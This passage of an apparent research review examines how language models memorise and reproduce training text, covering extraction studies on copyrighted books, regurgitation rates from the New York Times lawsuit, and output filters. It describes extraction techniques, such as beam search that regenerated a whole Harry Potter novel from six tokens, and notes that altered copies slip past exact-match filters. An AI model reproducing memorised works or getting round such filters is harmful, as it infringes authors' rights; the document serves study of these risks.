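The two studies give different advice about when in training to include sensitive data. Wei and colleagues suggest putting it early, while Leybzon tentatively advises against both the beginning and the end. Wei and colleagues have the stronger evidence because they controlled when the text appeared, though only in models with 1 billion weights. The position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) describes it as an open problem to predict, before training a large model, which particular passages it will memorise.

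### Does learning require memorisation?

Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that learning well requires some memorisation. Suppose a program learns to name birds from photographs. A thousand rare species each account for 0.01% of all photographs, or 10% together, and the training data has one picture of each. Some other pictures in the data have the wrong name. The program has no statistical way to distinguish a mislabelled picture from the only picture of a rare species. If it ignores every one-off picture, it will misname most of that 10%. To come close to the best possible accuracy, it has to memorise the names attached to one-off pictures, including some wrong names.

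Feldman's definition of memorisation concerns labels. A model has memorised a picture's label if it gives that label after training on the picture but probably would not have otherwise. A label such as a bird's name contains little information, whereas a page of a novel has hundreds of tokens, and a model could learn the plot without the wording. Even for labels, it is unclear how far the theory extends to typical datasets, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025).

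The argument is strongest where a user wants the exact words, as with a telephone number, a statute or a poem. It is much weaker for long stretches of ordinary prose. Training methods that prevent most verbatim recall, described below, have had little effect on test scores, which also suggests that most long copies are unnecessary.

### How much can a model hold?

Morris and colleagues arrived at their estimate of 3.6 bits per weight by training small models on random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits of information, and a sequence of 64 tokens carried 704. With no general knowledge to subtract, their compression measure is simply:

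memorised bits = (number of sequences × 704) − bits needed using the model

The amount the models memorised rose as training data was added, then levelled off. Storing the weights at twice the precision raised the average maximum only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

For a model with 8 billion weights and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the calculation is:

8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits

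28.8 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.002 bits per token

On average, then, the model can store almost nothing about each token, but it could still store some whole books. Suppose a novel has 135,000 tokens (about 100,000 words), and storing it takes 4 bits per token beyond what the model has learned about English in general. The novel then takes 540,000 bits, and a thousand such novels would take up less than 2% of the model's capacity. One copy of each would make up less than 0.001% of the corpus.

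Training encourages a model to use its capacity on repeated passages, because the loss adds up over every occurrence. A passage that appears a thousand times takes about as much capacity to store as one that appears once, but storing it reduces the loss roughly a thousand times as much. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) estimated that verbatim training text took up about 10% of the capacity of the largest GPT-Neo model.

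The figure of 3.6 bits is less certain than the conclusion. Morris and colleagues measured it on models with at most 20 million weights, 400 times smaller than the one in this example. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per weight in a similar experiment with random labels. Even at that rate, the thousand novels would take up less than a tenth of the model's capacity.

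Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text after carefully removing duplicates. As the corpus grew, the extraction rate for training text fell until it matched the rate for unseen text. The passages the models could still complete were therefore ones they could predict without having seen them. This is further evidence that repetition drives most extraction.

### Removing duplicates

The simplest way to prevent memorisation is to delete repeated text before training. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence about wedding design 61,036 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. They used two methods to remove repeats. The first sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, which puts identical passages next to each other. It then deletes repeats of 50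 tokens or more. The second compares the sets of five-token phrases in whole documents and removes documents that are nearly the same.

When a language model was trained without deduplication, over 1% of the tokens it produced unprompted belonged to passages copied from the corpus. Deduplication cut this about tenfold. Deleting exact repeats removed 7% of the tokens in C4 and 19% in a collection of news articles. Models trained on the deduplicated text predicted new text at least as well as those trained on the original, and training took less time, even including the time spent on deduplication.

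Removing exact repeats from the training data helps much less with the most repeated text. Carlini and colleagues tested the same models and found that this lowered extraction from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages that originally had fewer than 35 copies. It did not help for passages with more than about 100 copies, probably because many near-copies remained.

### Changing what the model learns from

In *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024) proposed leaving some tokens out of the loss. The model still reads these tokens but is never trained to predict them, so it has to guess when it reaches them in its own output. A formula applied to the preceding 13 tokens determines whether a token is left out, so every copy of a passage has the same gaps and the model cannot learn the missing tokens from another copy.

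A few uncertain tokens are enough to break up a long copy. If a model has a 99.9% chance of getting each token right, it reproduces 256 tokens perfectly 77% of the time. If that chance falls to 95% on every third token, it does so about 1% of the time.

Hans and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on 100 Wikipedia articles, going through them 100 times. With ordinary training, the model memorised 84 of the articles. When they left a quarter of the tokens out of the loss, it memorised none. In a more realistic test, a smaller model's benchmark scores barely changed. However, a model trained this way needs about a third more text to learn from the same number of tokens.

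Developers have since used the method at full scale. The technical report *Apertus* (2025) describes Swiss models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The models showed no measurable memorisation of inserted book excerpts, even after 128 exposures. The method may not fully explain the contrast with the 248 perfect copies in Xu and colleagues' experiment, because the excerpts were about 180 times more diluted in Apertus's corpus, and dilution alone reduces memorisation.

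Skipping some tokens during training did not always prevent memorisation. Of 10,672 excerpts, Apertus largely reproduced 22, all from works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. Web copies of these texts have different line breaks, so the formula skipped different tokens in different copies. The model could then learn from one copy the tokens skipped in another.

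### Why one test finds too little

Most of the rates above come from one model and one kind of prompt. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2025) tested many combinations of models and prompts on the same 100,000 sequences from the corpus of the Pythia models. Several versions of a prompt, some of them only shortened or given random characters at the front, together extracted over 20% more text than a single prompt. Using several checkpoints of one model raised the total by up to half.

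Larger models reproduced more training text overall, but the model with 6.9 billion weights completed many sequences that the one with 12 billion could not. Combining prompts, model sizes and checkpoints at least doubled the extraction rate. Combined tests also found more memorised text than single tests did in models trained on deduplicated text.

A matched comparison would have to test unseen passages with the same prompts and models as seen ones. A company that tests only its newest model with one standard prompt will miss passages that users could extract with another prompt or from an older version that is still available.

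## How much of a book can be recovered from a language model?

A model can have a low average extraction rate and still have memorised entire novels. Llama 3.1 70B appears to have memorised about 0.6% of the passages in Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that was part of its training data, yet it has memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. An average is therefore little help in judging how much of a particular book a model has memorised, which requires testing the whole book.

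### Testing every part of a book

A. Feder Cooper, Mark Lemley and seven colleagues ran such tests on 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, which they released in 2025 and have since revised. They used 14 open-weight models, all from 2024 or earlier. Anyone can download these models' weights, so a researcher can calculate the exact probability of any passage instead of sampling outputs and checking for matches. The team picked 100 of the books at random from Books3. They chose the other 100 deliberately, including bestsellers, some obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta, so the 200 books are not a representative sample.

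The researchers moved the 100-token window described earlier through each book ten characters at a time, using 50 tokens as the prompt and 50 as the suffix. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, which makes about 27,000 tests. The tests overlap because nobody outside the developer knows how the text was divided for training, and a model may recall a passage from one starting point but not from another.

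A suffix counts as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%, or one try in a thousand. That requires an average of about 87% per token. The measure for the whole book is:

coverage = characters inside at least one extracted suffix ÷ all characters in the book

Llama 3.1 70B had 96.3% coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Coverage fell to 75.4% with a stricter threshold of 10%, and to 43.3% with a threshold of 50%. The last figure means that for more than two-fifths of the novel, there is a prompt after which the model has at least a 50% chance of producing the next 50 tokens exactly.

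The team checked the threshold on books that the models could not have memorised, including Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, published in 2025. Excluding the copyright notice and some popular quotations, the most probable of about 62,000 suffixes in that book had a probability of roughly one in ten quadrillion, far below the 0.1% threshold. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose developers say they did not train it on whole copyrighted books. In Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, Phi 4 could complete only text that many websites reprint, such as verses from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech.

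A threshold this far above the controls produces very few false positives, but it misses a lot of memorised text. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *The Da Vinci Code* is 10.1% by this measure, compared with 68.5% when the threshold is matched to a newer Dan Brown novel.

### Differences between books and between models

The table shows coverage at the 0.1% threshold for seven of the 200 books. Apart from Pythia, the models are of similar size.

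| Book | Pythia 12B | Llama 1 65B | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek V1 67B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 34.8% | 96.3% | 12.0% | 58.2% |
| *The Great Gatsby* | 1.5% | 73.6% | 88.8% | 23.7% | 26.9% |
| *1984* | 1.9% | 67.3% | 81.2% | 12.5% | 30.6% |
| *Ulysses* | 0.1% | 1.6% | 76.1% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| *The Alchemist* | 0.7% | 11.9% | 49.1% | 3.9% | 5.8% |
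| *Beloved* | 0.1% | 1.9% | 12.5% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Most of the 200 books had results similar to the last row, *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. No model had more than 0.5% coverage of it. Even Phi 4 scored 0.25%, so much of the text recovered is probably standard material such as the copyright page. The figure for *1984* is slightly too low, because the Books3 file includes an editor's foreword and an appendix that Llama 3.1 70B has not memorised. The model has memorised almost all of Orwell's novel itself.

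A book's popularity is only a rough guide to how much of it can be recovered. *Gone Girl* and *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo* were huge bestsellers, but Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of them was 2.1% and 1.2%. Its coverage of *Ulysses*, which far fewer people have read to the end, was 76.1%. This fits the evidence that the number of copies in the training data matters more than fame. *Ulysses* is out of copyright in the United States and complete texts are easy to find online, whereas a recent thriller may sell millions of copies while little of its text appears on websites. Copyright status cannot be the whole explanation, since the Potter novels are still in copyright.

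The differences between models are harder to explain. Meta trained every Llama model in the study on Books3, yet coverage of *Ulysses* rose from 1.6% in Llama 1 65B to 10.1% in Llama 2 70B and 65.7% in Llama 3 70B, though the three models are similar in size. Cooper and Lemley's team attributes such gaps to training choices, but Meta has not published enough detail to identify which ones.

The developers of the DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma models in the study have not disclosed whether they used Books3. High coverage of distinctive prose shows that a model trained on those passages, but it doesn't show where the passages came from. For instance, the seven largest models all memorised the same two passages of *Beloved*. Both contain famous lines that recur across the web, so some of these models may never have trained on the whole novel.

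### Longer prompts and looser matches

These figures depend heavily on the 50-token prompt. When the team prompted Llama 3.1 70B with 800 tokens of *Beloved* at a time, coverage rose from 12.5% to nearly 80%. But longer prompts did not make passages extractable if the model had not memorised them. In *We Were Eight Years in Power*, little of one stretch of roughly 45,000 characters could be extracted at any prompt length.

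Exact matching also misses near-verbatim copies. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, by several of the same researchers, gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of producing one suffix exactly. Its greedy continuation, which differed slightly from Fitzgerald's text, had a 14.8% chance, and another close variant had a 6.7% chance. The chance of getting any one of the three was therefore 35.8%.

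With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has more than a trillion variants that differ from it in at most two places, too many to add up their probabilities one by one. Random sampling also takes a lot of computation, because a reliable estimate for a passage near the 0.1% threshold requires about 100,000 outputs. The beam search described earlier avoids both problems by following only the 20 most probable partial continuations.

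For one *Gatsby* passage that the model had about a 1% chance of generating near-verbatim, the search found 89% of the probability estimated from 10,000 random samples. Twenty random samples, which take about as much computation as the search, included no near-verbatim copies.

In tests of OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia text, the share of passages above the threshold rose from 1.42% with exact matching to 2.57% with small edits allowed. Some passages had no chance of being reproduced exactly but a more than 85% chance of being reproduced nearly verbatim. An exact test would have counted these as safe, although a user would usually have received a copy with a trivial change. Allowing edits also makes it easier for text the model never saw in training to match, so the looser test's threshold needs separate controls.

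The researchers found that beam search can often produce a nearly exact copy of a passage in one attempt, even when the passage has a probability of only 0.1%, because it looks for probable text. Random sampling would take about a thousand attempts on average to produce such a passage.

### A whole novel from six tokens

Even when coverage is high, a person may not be able to read the book by asking the model for it. The coverage test supplies 50 tokens of the real text to get the next 50, so a person would need at least half the book to get the other half. Some suffixes would take a thousand random tries, and nothing would show which output was correct.

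Cooper and Lemley's team therefore tried to recover all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B, starting with only the words "Mr. and Mrs. D", six tokens from its first line. Their program generated 50 tokens at a time with beam search and added each batch to the prompt, dropping the oldest text once the prompt reached 3,000 tokens. From then on, the prompt contained only what the model had written. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so the program inserted a heading such as "CHAPTER THREE" and continued generating.

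The output was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book. After standardizing some formatting, the team compared the two texts word by word and got a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in spacing, capital letters and the marks that indicate italics. Very occasionally, the model skipped a one-line paragraph.

This result is hard to reconcile with the argument that the person doing the extraction supplies much of the text. The researchers tried a handful of search settings and added the chapter headings, but six tokens and some chapter numbers are not enough to specify a novel. Beam search involves no random draws, so the result was not a lucky sample.

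It is also an extreme case. The team chose this book and this model because the coverage test had already shown exceptionally high probabilities throughout the book, and they say that most of the other books they tested are not like it. A book with 10% coverage could not be generated continuously in this way, because the model would start writing its own text at the first paragraph it had not memorised.

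### Commercial models

Outside researchers usually cannot see a commercial model's weights, so they have to measure what it outputs. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering between 4.0% and 95.8% of the same Harry Potter novel from four commercial models released in 2025.

None of the studies in this section tested a model released in 2026, and newer models may recall more or less text than the ones tested. Coverage of *Ulysses* increased more than sixfold from one generation of Llama to the next, while the training method used for Apertus shows that a developer can prevent most verbatim recall.

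### Coverage built from five-word matches

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives a second, disputed set of figures for commercial models. (This is not the Liu team that deleted passages from training data and retrained a model.) The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose, then tested them on 81 books that were not in the fine-tuning data. They reported coverage of up to 85–90% and single verbatim runs of more than 460 words.

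"Coverage" has a different meaning here. Liu and colleagues gave a model a detailed summary of each excerpt, collected 100 outputs and searched them for runs of five or more words that also occurred in the book. They removed words that repeated a five-word run from the prompt. Coverage is the share of the book's words that fall inside at least one remaining match from any output. A match in Cooper and Lemley's study is 50 tokens long, or about 37 words, and directly continues the real text before it. The 96% for *Harry Potter* and the 90% here are therefore not comparable.

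The 85–90% figure is also the top of the range. When the fine-tuning data came from other books by the same author, average coverage was 35.2% over 30 books. In a second experiment, the fine-tuning data came only from Haruki Murakami's novels, and average coverage was 48.5% over 51 books by other authors.

Cooper argues that this measure is unreliable unless researchers also run it on unseen books, because the matches are short and the prompts are full of plot detail. In Cooper's invented example, based on *The Lord of the Rings*, the summary mentions a hobbit named Frodo, a companion named Sam and a decision to go down to the marsh. The model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which happens to match the invented original. All eight words count as memorised because no five of them appear in a row in the summary.

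Liu and colleagues' own results show how little the coverage figure reveals about long copies. These are all for GPT-4o:

| Book | Coverage | Longest run in one output | Runs of more than 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Never Let Me Go* | 60.8% | 225 words | 117 |
| *Conversations with Friends* | 45.1% | 21 words | 1 |
| *Atonement* | 31.1% | 149 words | 29 |
| *Eileen* | 30.0% | 23 words | 1 |

*Atonement* and *Eileen* have almost the same coverage, but only one shows clear signs of long-range memorisation. Cooper found that 24 of 243 book-model combinations had coverage between 20% and 51% even though no output contained a run of more than 20 words from its excerpt.

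### What the controls can and cannot rule out

Liu and colleagues revised their paper in November 2026, two months after Cooper's critique. The revision does not cite the critique, but several of its experiments are relevant to the dispute.

The Murakami experiment tests whether the models had learned an author's style, or even sentences, during fine-tuning. GPT-4o cannot have learned the wording of *The Handmaid's Tale* from Murakami's novels. Fine-tuning on public-domain books, or on random pairs of authors, led to similar coverage. These results are good evidence that any long copied passages came from the original training. They do not show how much the summaries contributed, because the prompts still described the test books in detail.

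Another control replaced the real books in the fine-tuning data with synthetic stories. If the task alone produced high coverage, these models should have scored about as well as the others. Their scores were much lower, though not close to zero, which supports Liu and colleagues. GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* was 6.3% before any fine-tuning and 19.4% after fine-tuning on synthetic stories, while its longest run stayed at 18 words. The simplest explanation is that the model became better at turning a summary into a story, which produced more short matches. Cooper rightly points out that 19.4% cannot be negligible in a control and also count as a fifth of a book in the main results.

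Fine-tuning on real novels might increase this effect, since it could teach a model to use more phrases typical of novels. The gap between the results of fine-tuning on real and synthetic data may therefore reflect some improvement in style as well as recovered memory.

The November version also estimates how many matches arise by chance. Liu and colleagues scored the outputs for one book against an unrelated book and found an average coverage of 11.1%. They regard this as far below their main results, but it is nearly a third of the 35.2% average. It probably also understates chance matching, because outputs about an unrelated book do not contain the names, places and events of the book they are scored against. A summary of an unseen novel would supply these, and nobody has reported what coverage that would produce.

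Liu and colleagues also tested whether summaries that share more words with the original lead to more copying. Across 73,170 pairs of excerpts and models, the correlations were all close to zero, between −0.09 and +0.09. But the test used the longest match for each excerpt rather than the coverage figure, and long matches are the least likely to be explained by a summary. It therefore doesn't show how many of the five- and six-word matches came from the prompt.

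They also found that coverage was high for much the same books in all three models, with correlations of at least 0.90, and for much the same words within those books. Shared training data would explain this overlap, but it would also be partly explained by all three models having the same summaries to work from.

### Which results survive

Long verbatim runs are evidence that the text came from the model rather than the prompt. DeepSeek V3.1 reproduced more than 400 consecutive words of Joan Didion's *Slouching Towards Bethlehem*, including an aside about putting one's head in a paper bag to stop crying. The summary in the prompt mentioned the paper bag but could not have supplied Didion's wording for the whole passage. Cooper accepts that a run of 200 words could not realistically come from rearranging a prompt.

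In the paper, 39.9% of GPT-4o's verbatim runs longer than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the excerpt summarized in the prompt. The share was 21.1% for Gemini and 14.3% for DeepSeek. A summary of one scene is unlikely to contain the exact wording of another, so prompt leakage is a poor explanation for these matches.

Results from an open model, Llama 3.1 405B, provide supporting evidence. Its base version reached 92.0% coverage, with matched stretches of up to 2,680 words. Post-trained versions reached 10.5–24.5%, and further fine-tuning brought coverage back up to 49.7–80.3%. These percentages have the same weakness as the others, but the pattern agrees with other evidence that post-training can hide memorised text without removing it.

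Liu and colleagues also searched for the source of the copied text by looking for the longest runs from each book in two web collections of about 3.7 and 4.5 trillion tokens. Even when they ignored capitals and punctuation, about 13% of the runs longer than 150 words were in neither collection. Of the 81 books, 80 were in Books3 or Library Genesis, another pirate library. This evidence makes training on complete books more likely than training on scattered quotations alone, but it is circumstantial. Other companies' training data may include web pages that these two collections lack.

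The evidence does not establish that a model has memorised 85–90% of a particular book. The true share might be close to that for some titles and far below it for others. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the whole procedure on novels published after the models' training ended, or count only matches too long to be coincidence.

### The cost of reconstruction

Even an accurate coverage figure would not show that a reader could recover the book from the model. The matches in Liu and colleagues' experiment are scattered through 100 outputs per excerpt, surrounded by invented text and sometimes out of order. A reader would need the original to write the summaries and to tell which words came from it.

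Cooper estimates that measuring the 81 whole books required at least 810 million tokens of output from each model. At OpenAI's prices, GPT-4o's output would cost between $11,500 and $14,400, or roughly $140 to $180 per book. This would recover only fragments, and a complete copy costs much less in a bookshop. Generating 100 outputs for a single excerpt would cost less than a dollar, but a person who wanted that passage would still have to know what happens in it, and could not recognise the correct version without already having the text.

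## How often do models copy in ordinary use?

Somebody who sets out to copy a book from a chatbot can sometimes get most of it. When Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Pro output 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel without any tricks to overcome refusals. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining regurgitation*, puts the cost at $2.44. GPT-4.1 produced only about 4% of the book after 5,179 attempts. These tests are weak evidence of how often someone who asks for a recipe or a news summary receives a copied passage, because few people paste in the start of a novel and ask for the rest.

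Measuring how often models copy in ordinary use takes a large sample of real conversations, which AI companies seldom release. The best public evidence comes from the copyright case that the *New York Times* and four other news groups are pursuing against OpenAI and Microsoft. The court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with users' personal details masked. The conversations date from December 2022 to November 2024, according to *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Anderson Kill, so they come from models that are now at least two years old.

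### Twenty-four passages in 20 million conversations

In September 2026 both sides asked the court to decide central questions without a trial. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) reports that the company's expert searched the sample for the publishers' articles and found 24 instances of verbatim regurgitation, or about one per 833,000 conversations. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a 95% range of roughly one in 560,000 to one in 1.3 million.

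The last four rows of this table are rates from the publishers' own experts, as reported by their opponent, OpenAI, in its brief.

| Expert for | Rate | One conversation in |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.00012% | 833,000 |
| The *Times* and the Daily News group | 0.00011% | 909,000 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 5 million |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 12.5 million |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 50 million |

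The experts cannot all have used the same sample, since a rate of one in 50 million cannot come from 20 million conversations. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) describes a March 2026 order for another 88 million conversations, all from before OpenAI installed a filter against regurgitation. Some experts searched 108 million conversations, apparently the two sets combined. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, the two sides' experts identified 68 alleged copies in those 108 million in their opening reports, or about one in 1.6 million.

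In a parallel case brought by authors, OpenAI (2026) reports that its expert searched the same 20 million conversations for text from 212 books and found 14 verbatim or near-verbatim passages. Twelve were 32 words or shorter, and the other two had 67 and 122 words. By OpenAI's account, the authors' side found 31 such passages in 108 million conversations. OpenAI also says that no passage exceeded 0.017% of a book, but this is hard to reconcile with the 122-word passage, which would have to come from a book more than twice as long as *A Game of Thrones*. The authors' brief, *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026), has a section on copyrighted material reaching users, but the evidence in it is blacked out in the public version.

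### Deliberate testing in the same cases

Both sides also tried to make the models copy. According to OpenAI, its expert submitted prompts about 710 randomly selected articles and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 outputs. This suggests that simply asking about an article rarely makes a model reproduce its text. The test was too small to confirm a rate as low as one in 833,000, because finding no copying in 68,000 outputs rules out only rates above about one in 23,000.

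The expert then aimed more than 9,400 adversarial prompts at 19 articles, one from each news outlet in the case, and recovered 2.3% of their content on average. Experts for the *Times*, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis used more than 250 million prompts, some on models and settings unavailable in the consumer version of ChatGPT. OpenAI reports that these experts obtained partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of the publishers' articles and, on average, recovered less than 4.4% of each partly copied article.

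Multiplying the last two figures gives about 0.11% of the publishers' text, if the copied articles are of typical length. OpenAI's expert therefore recovered about 20 times as much per article as the publishers' experts did. A likely reason is that the OpenAI test used about 500 prompts per article, while 250 million prompts spread over the publishers' whole archives would come to only a few dozen per article. The OpenAI sample is also very small, so one heavily memorised article could raise its average a lot.

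Small percentages can also represent many articles. PPC Land reports that the case involves 6,030,928 *Times* articles, and 2.6% of that is about 157,000.

The authors' expert used more than 5.3 million prompts, nearly all of which contained a passage from a book and an instruction to continue it. OpenAI reports that the longest unbroken copy was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, or 0.62% of the book. For comparison, the longest verbatim news passages in users' conversations were 29 and 43 words long.

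### The publishers' answer

The publishers dispute the sample itself. Their *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026), filed in July, alleges that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the *Times* sued, and continued to do so after a court ordered it in May 2025 to preserve them. Many were chats that users had deleted or chosen not to save. The publishers also allege that OpenAI deleted or replaced about 10% of the conversations selected for the sample. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, and to find that complete records would have shown "substantial and systematic" regurgitation. OpenAI has defended its deletions on the grounds of users' privacy.

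The replacements alone are unlikely to change the result much. They amount to about two million conversations, which would have to contain 24 more copies to double the count. That is about ten times the rate found in the whole sample. The effect of the wider deletions is harder to assess. People who use ChatGPT to get round a paywall might be especially likely to delete the chat or leave it unsaved, so the sample would miss the most relevant conversations. This suspicion is reasonable, but no public measurement supports it.

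Masking could be a bigger problem for the count. OpenAI first produced the sample with more than 19 billion redactions, which the magistrate judge said made it "unusable". A later version had fewer, but the publishers say it still hid some of their names and web addresses. News articles contain many names, and if the masking removed "Gustavo Dudamel" from a copied paragraph about the conductor, an exact search would find two short fragments or nothing, unless the expert allowed for the gap. Masking may partly explain why the recorded matches are short.

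The publishers have not offered a higher rate. According to PPC Land, they are holding back their claims about ChatGPT's outputs until the court rules on the sanctions. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the requests to decide the case without a trial were also still pending in early November.

### What the rate depends on

The count depends heavily on the minimum match length. Most extraction studies require 50 tokens, or about 37 words, and at least 12 of the 14 book passages would be too short to count. With the five-word minimum used in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, the same conversations would produce far more matches, most of them ordinary phrases.

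The experts searched for the plaintiffs' articles and books, so the figures leave out copying from every other newspaper, novel, website and song. If each publisher's expert searched mainly for that publisher's articles, this also helps explain the spread in the table, because the *Times* has millions of articles that could match, far more than The Intercept.

The rate of copying also depends on the denominator. The 14 book passages amount to one in 1.4 million conversations. Those conversations contain 95 million separate outputs, so the rate per output is one in 6.8 million. Both rates are correct, but the second makes copying look almost five times rarer.

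Most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with the news, so a publisher might find it more useful to measure copying as a share of the conversations that concern its journalism. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the publishers and their expert had expected 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample to contain relevant outputs. That would be 200 to 1,200 conversations. If the estimate was right and all 24 copies were in those conversations, 2% to 12% of them contained a verbatim passage. The estimate predates the search, so these percentages are only a rough guide to how much the denominator can change the result.

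### One in 833,000 at ChatGPT's scale

According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, more than a billion people use its models each week. If each had one conversation a week, a rate of one in 833,000 would produce about 1,200 conversations with a copied passage weekly, or 62,000 a year. Five conversations each would raise the weekly figure to 6,000. These totals cover only the five news groups' articles and assume that current models copy as often as the older ones did.

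A user who has 1,000 conversations in a year would have about a 0.12% chance of receiving such a passage, which would probably be a sentence or two long.

### Ordinary prompts compared with the whole web

Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) got a much higher figure by asking a broader question in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*. They gave chatbots everyday tasks, such as writing a letter or a tutorial, and compared the replies with a huge collection of web text. They counted every character inside a run of at least 50 characters, or about eight words, that also appeared in the collection. Up to 15% of the models' text overlapped, and a few replies matched online text entirely. People's writing on the same tasks overlapped far less.

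The 15% and the 0.00012% do not conflict, because the first is a share of text and the second is a share of conversations. Aerni and colleagues also counted much shorter matches, and they looked for matches anywhere on the web instead of in a list of disputed works. Many of their matches were stock phrases.

The human baseline shows that the tasks don't require writers to repeat so much existing text. The models may not have memorised all of the overlapping text, because chatbots may write more formulaic prose than people do. Separating memorisation from formulaic writing would require a matched comparison. Asking the models to be original reduced the average overlap but did not prevent the worst cases. The tested models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

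### Code assistants

Coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot suggest code as programmers type. Copying is a particular concern with code because much public code has licence conditions, such as crediting its author. In 2021 GitHub's Albert Ziegler examined 453,780 Python suggestions from an early Copilot trial and identified 41 main cases of copying, or about one in 11,000 suggestions. This was one case for every ten weeks that a programmer used the tool. At that rate, a company with 500 programmers would receive about 50 copied passages a week. Copilot mostly repeated code that appeared in many files, which fits the evidence that repetition increases memorisation.

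A later benchmark, *LiCoEval* (Weiwei Xu and colleagues, 2024), asked 14 models to write functions that already existed in open-source projects. For the best-performing models, 0.88% to 2.01% of the results were strikingly similar to the existing code. Because the prompts asked for specific functions, these figures don't estimate how often models copy in ordinary programming. Most of the models also failed to give accurate licence information, which a programmer would need to use the code lawfully.

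### How output filters work

A developer can check a model's output for copied text before the user sees it. OpenAI says it cannot compare every output with the trillions of words in its training data, so it uses a Bloom filter, which stores a list compactly and lets a program quickly check whether an item is probably on it. The list contains only sequences that OpenAI's internal tests found a model was more likely to reproduce.

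The filter starts as a long row of zeros. For each sequence on the list, several formulas turn the words into positions in the row, and the program changes the digits at those positions to ones. To check a new sequence, the program applies the same formulas. If any of the positions still has a zero, the sequence is definitely not on the list. If they all have ones, it probably is, although other sequences may have set those digits by chance. For a row of m digits, n stored sequences and k formulas, the chance of a false alarm is approximately:

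(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

A filter with ten bits per sequence and seven hash functions has a false-alarm rate of about 0.8%. It would need 125 megabytes for a hundred million sequences, whatever their length. A long reply contains hundreds of overlapping sequences, so a practical filter needs a lower false-alarm rate and therefore more memory.

This method finds only exact matches, because changing one word makes the formulas give different positions. Suppose a filter stores every run of 20 words in an article. If a model changes every twentieth word, each run contains one change and the whole article passes, even though 95% of its words are the same. Storing shorter runs would catch more altered copies, but would also block more common phrases.

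Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that blocked every exact match with the training data. As they report in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, the model still produced memorised text in slightly altered form. Small changes to the prompt's style were enough to cause this, and sometimes the prompt needed no change. GitHub offers a similar filter for Copilot that compares a suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with public code.

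Filters also complicate the counts from real conversations. An exact-match filter removes exact copies, so an expert who searches only for exact matches will miss the altered copies that get through. The search for books is less affected because it included near-verbatim passages.

However, there is little evidence that filtering explains the low counts. Even if all 68 alleged copies of news articles came from the 88 million conversations that predate the filter, the rate would be one in 1.3 million, lower than in the 20 million sample. The publishers say that ChatGPT fetched web pages in some conversations in the later sample but in none of the earlier ones. Some of the 24 passages may therefore be text that the model retrieved rather than memorised.

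## Do image and music generators copy their training data?

Image generators reproduce some of their training images almost exactly. These copies are harder to count than copied text because a copied photograph may differ slightly from the original in every pixel, and two unrelated pictures of a clear blue sky may be nearly identical. Most of the evidence concerns diffusion models, the type behind Stable Diffusion and many music and video generators.

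### From noise to a picture

To train a diffusion model, a program adds random noise to a training image and has a neural network predict the noise. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, write the noisy image as:

x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

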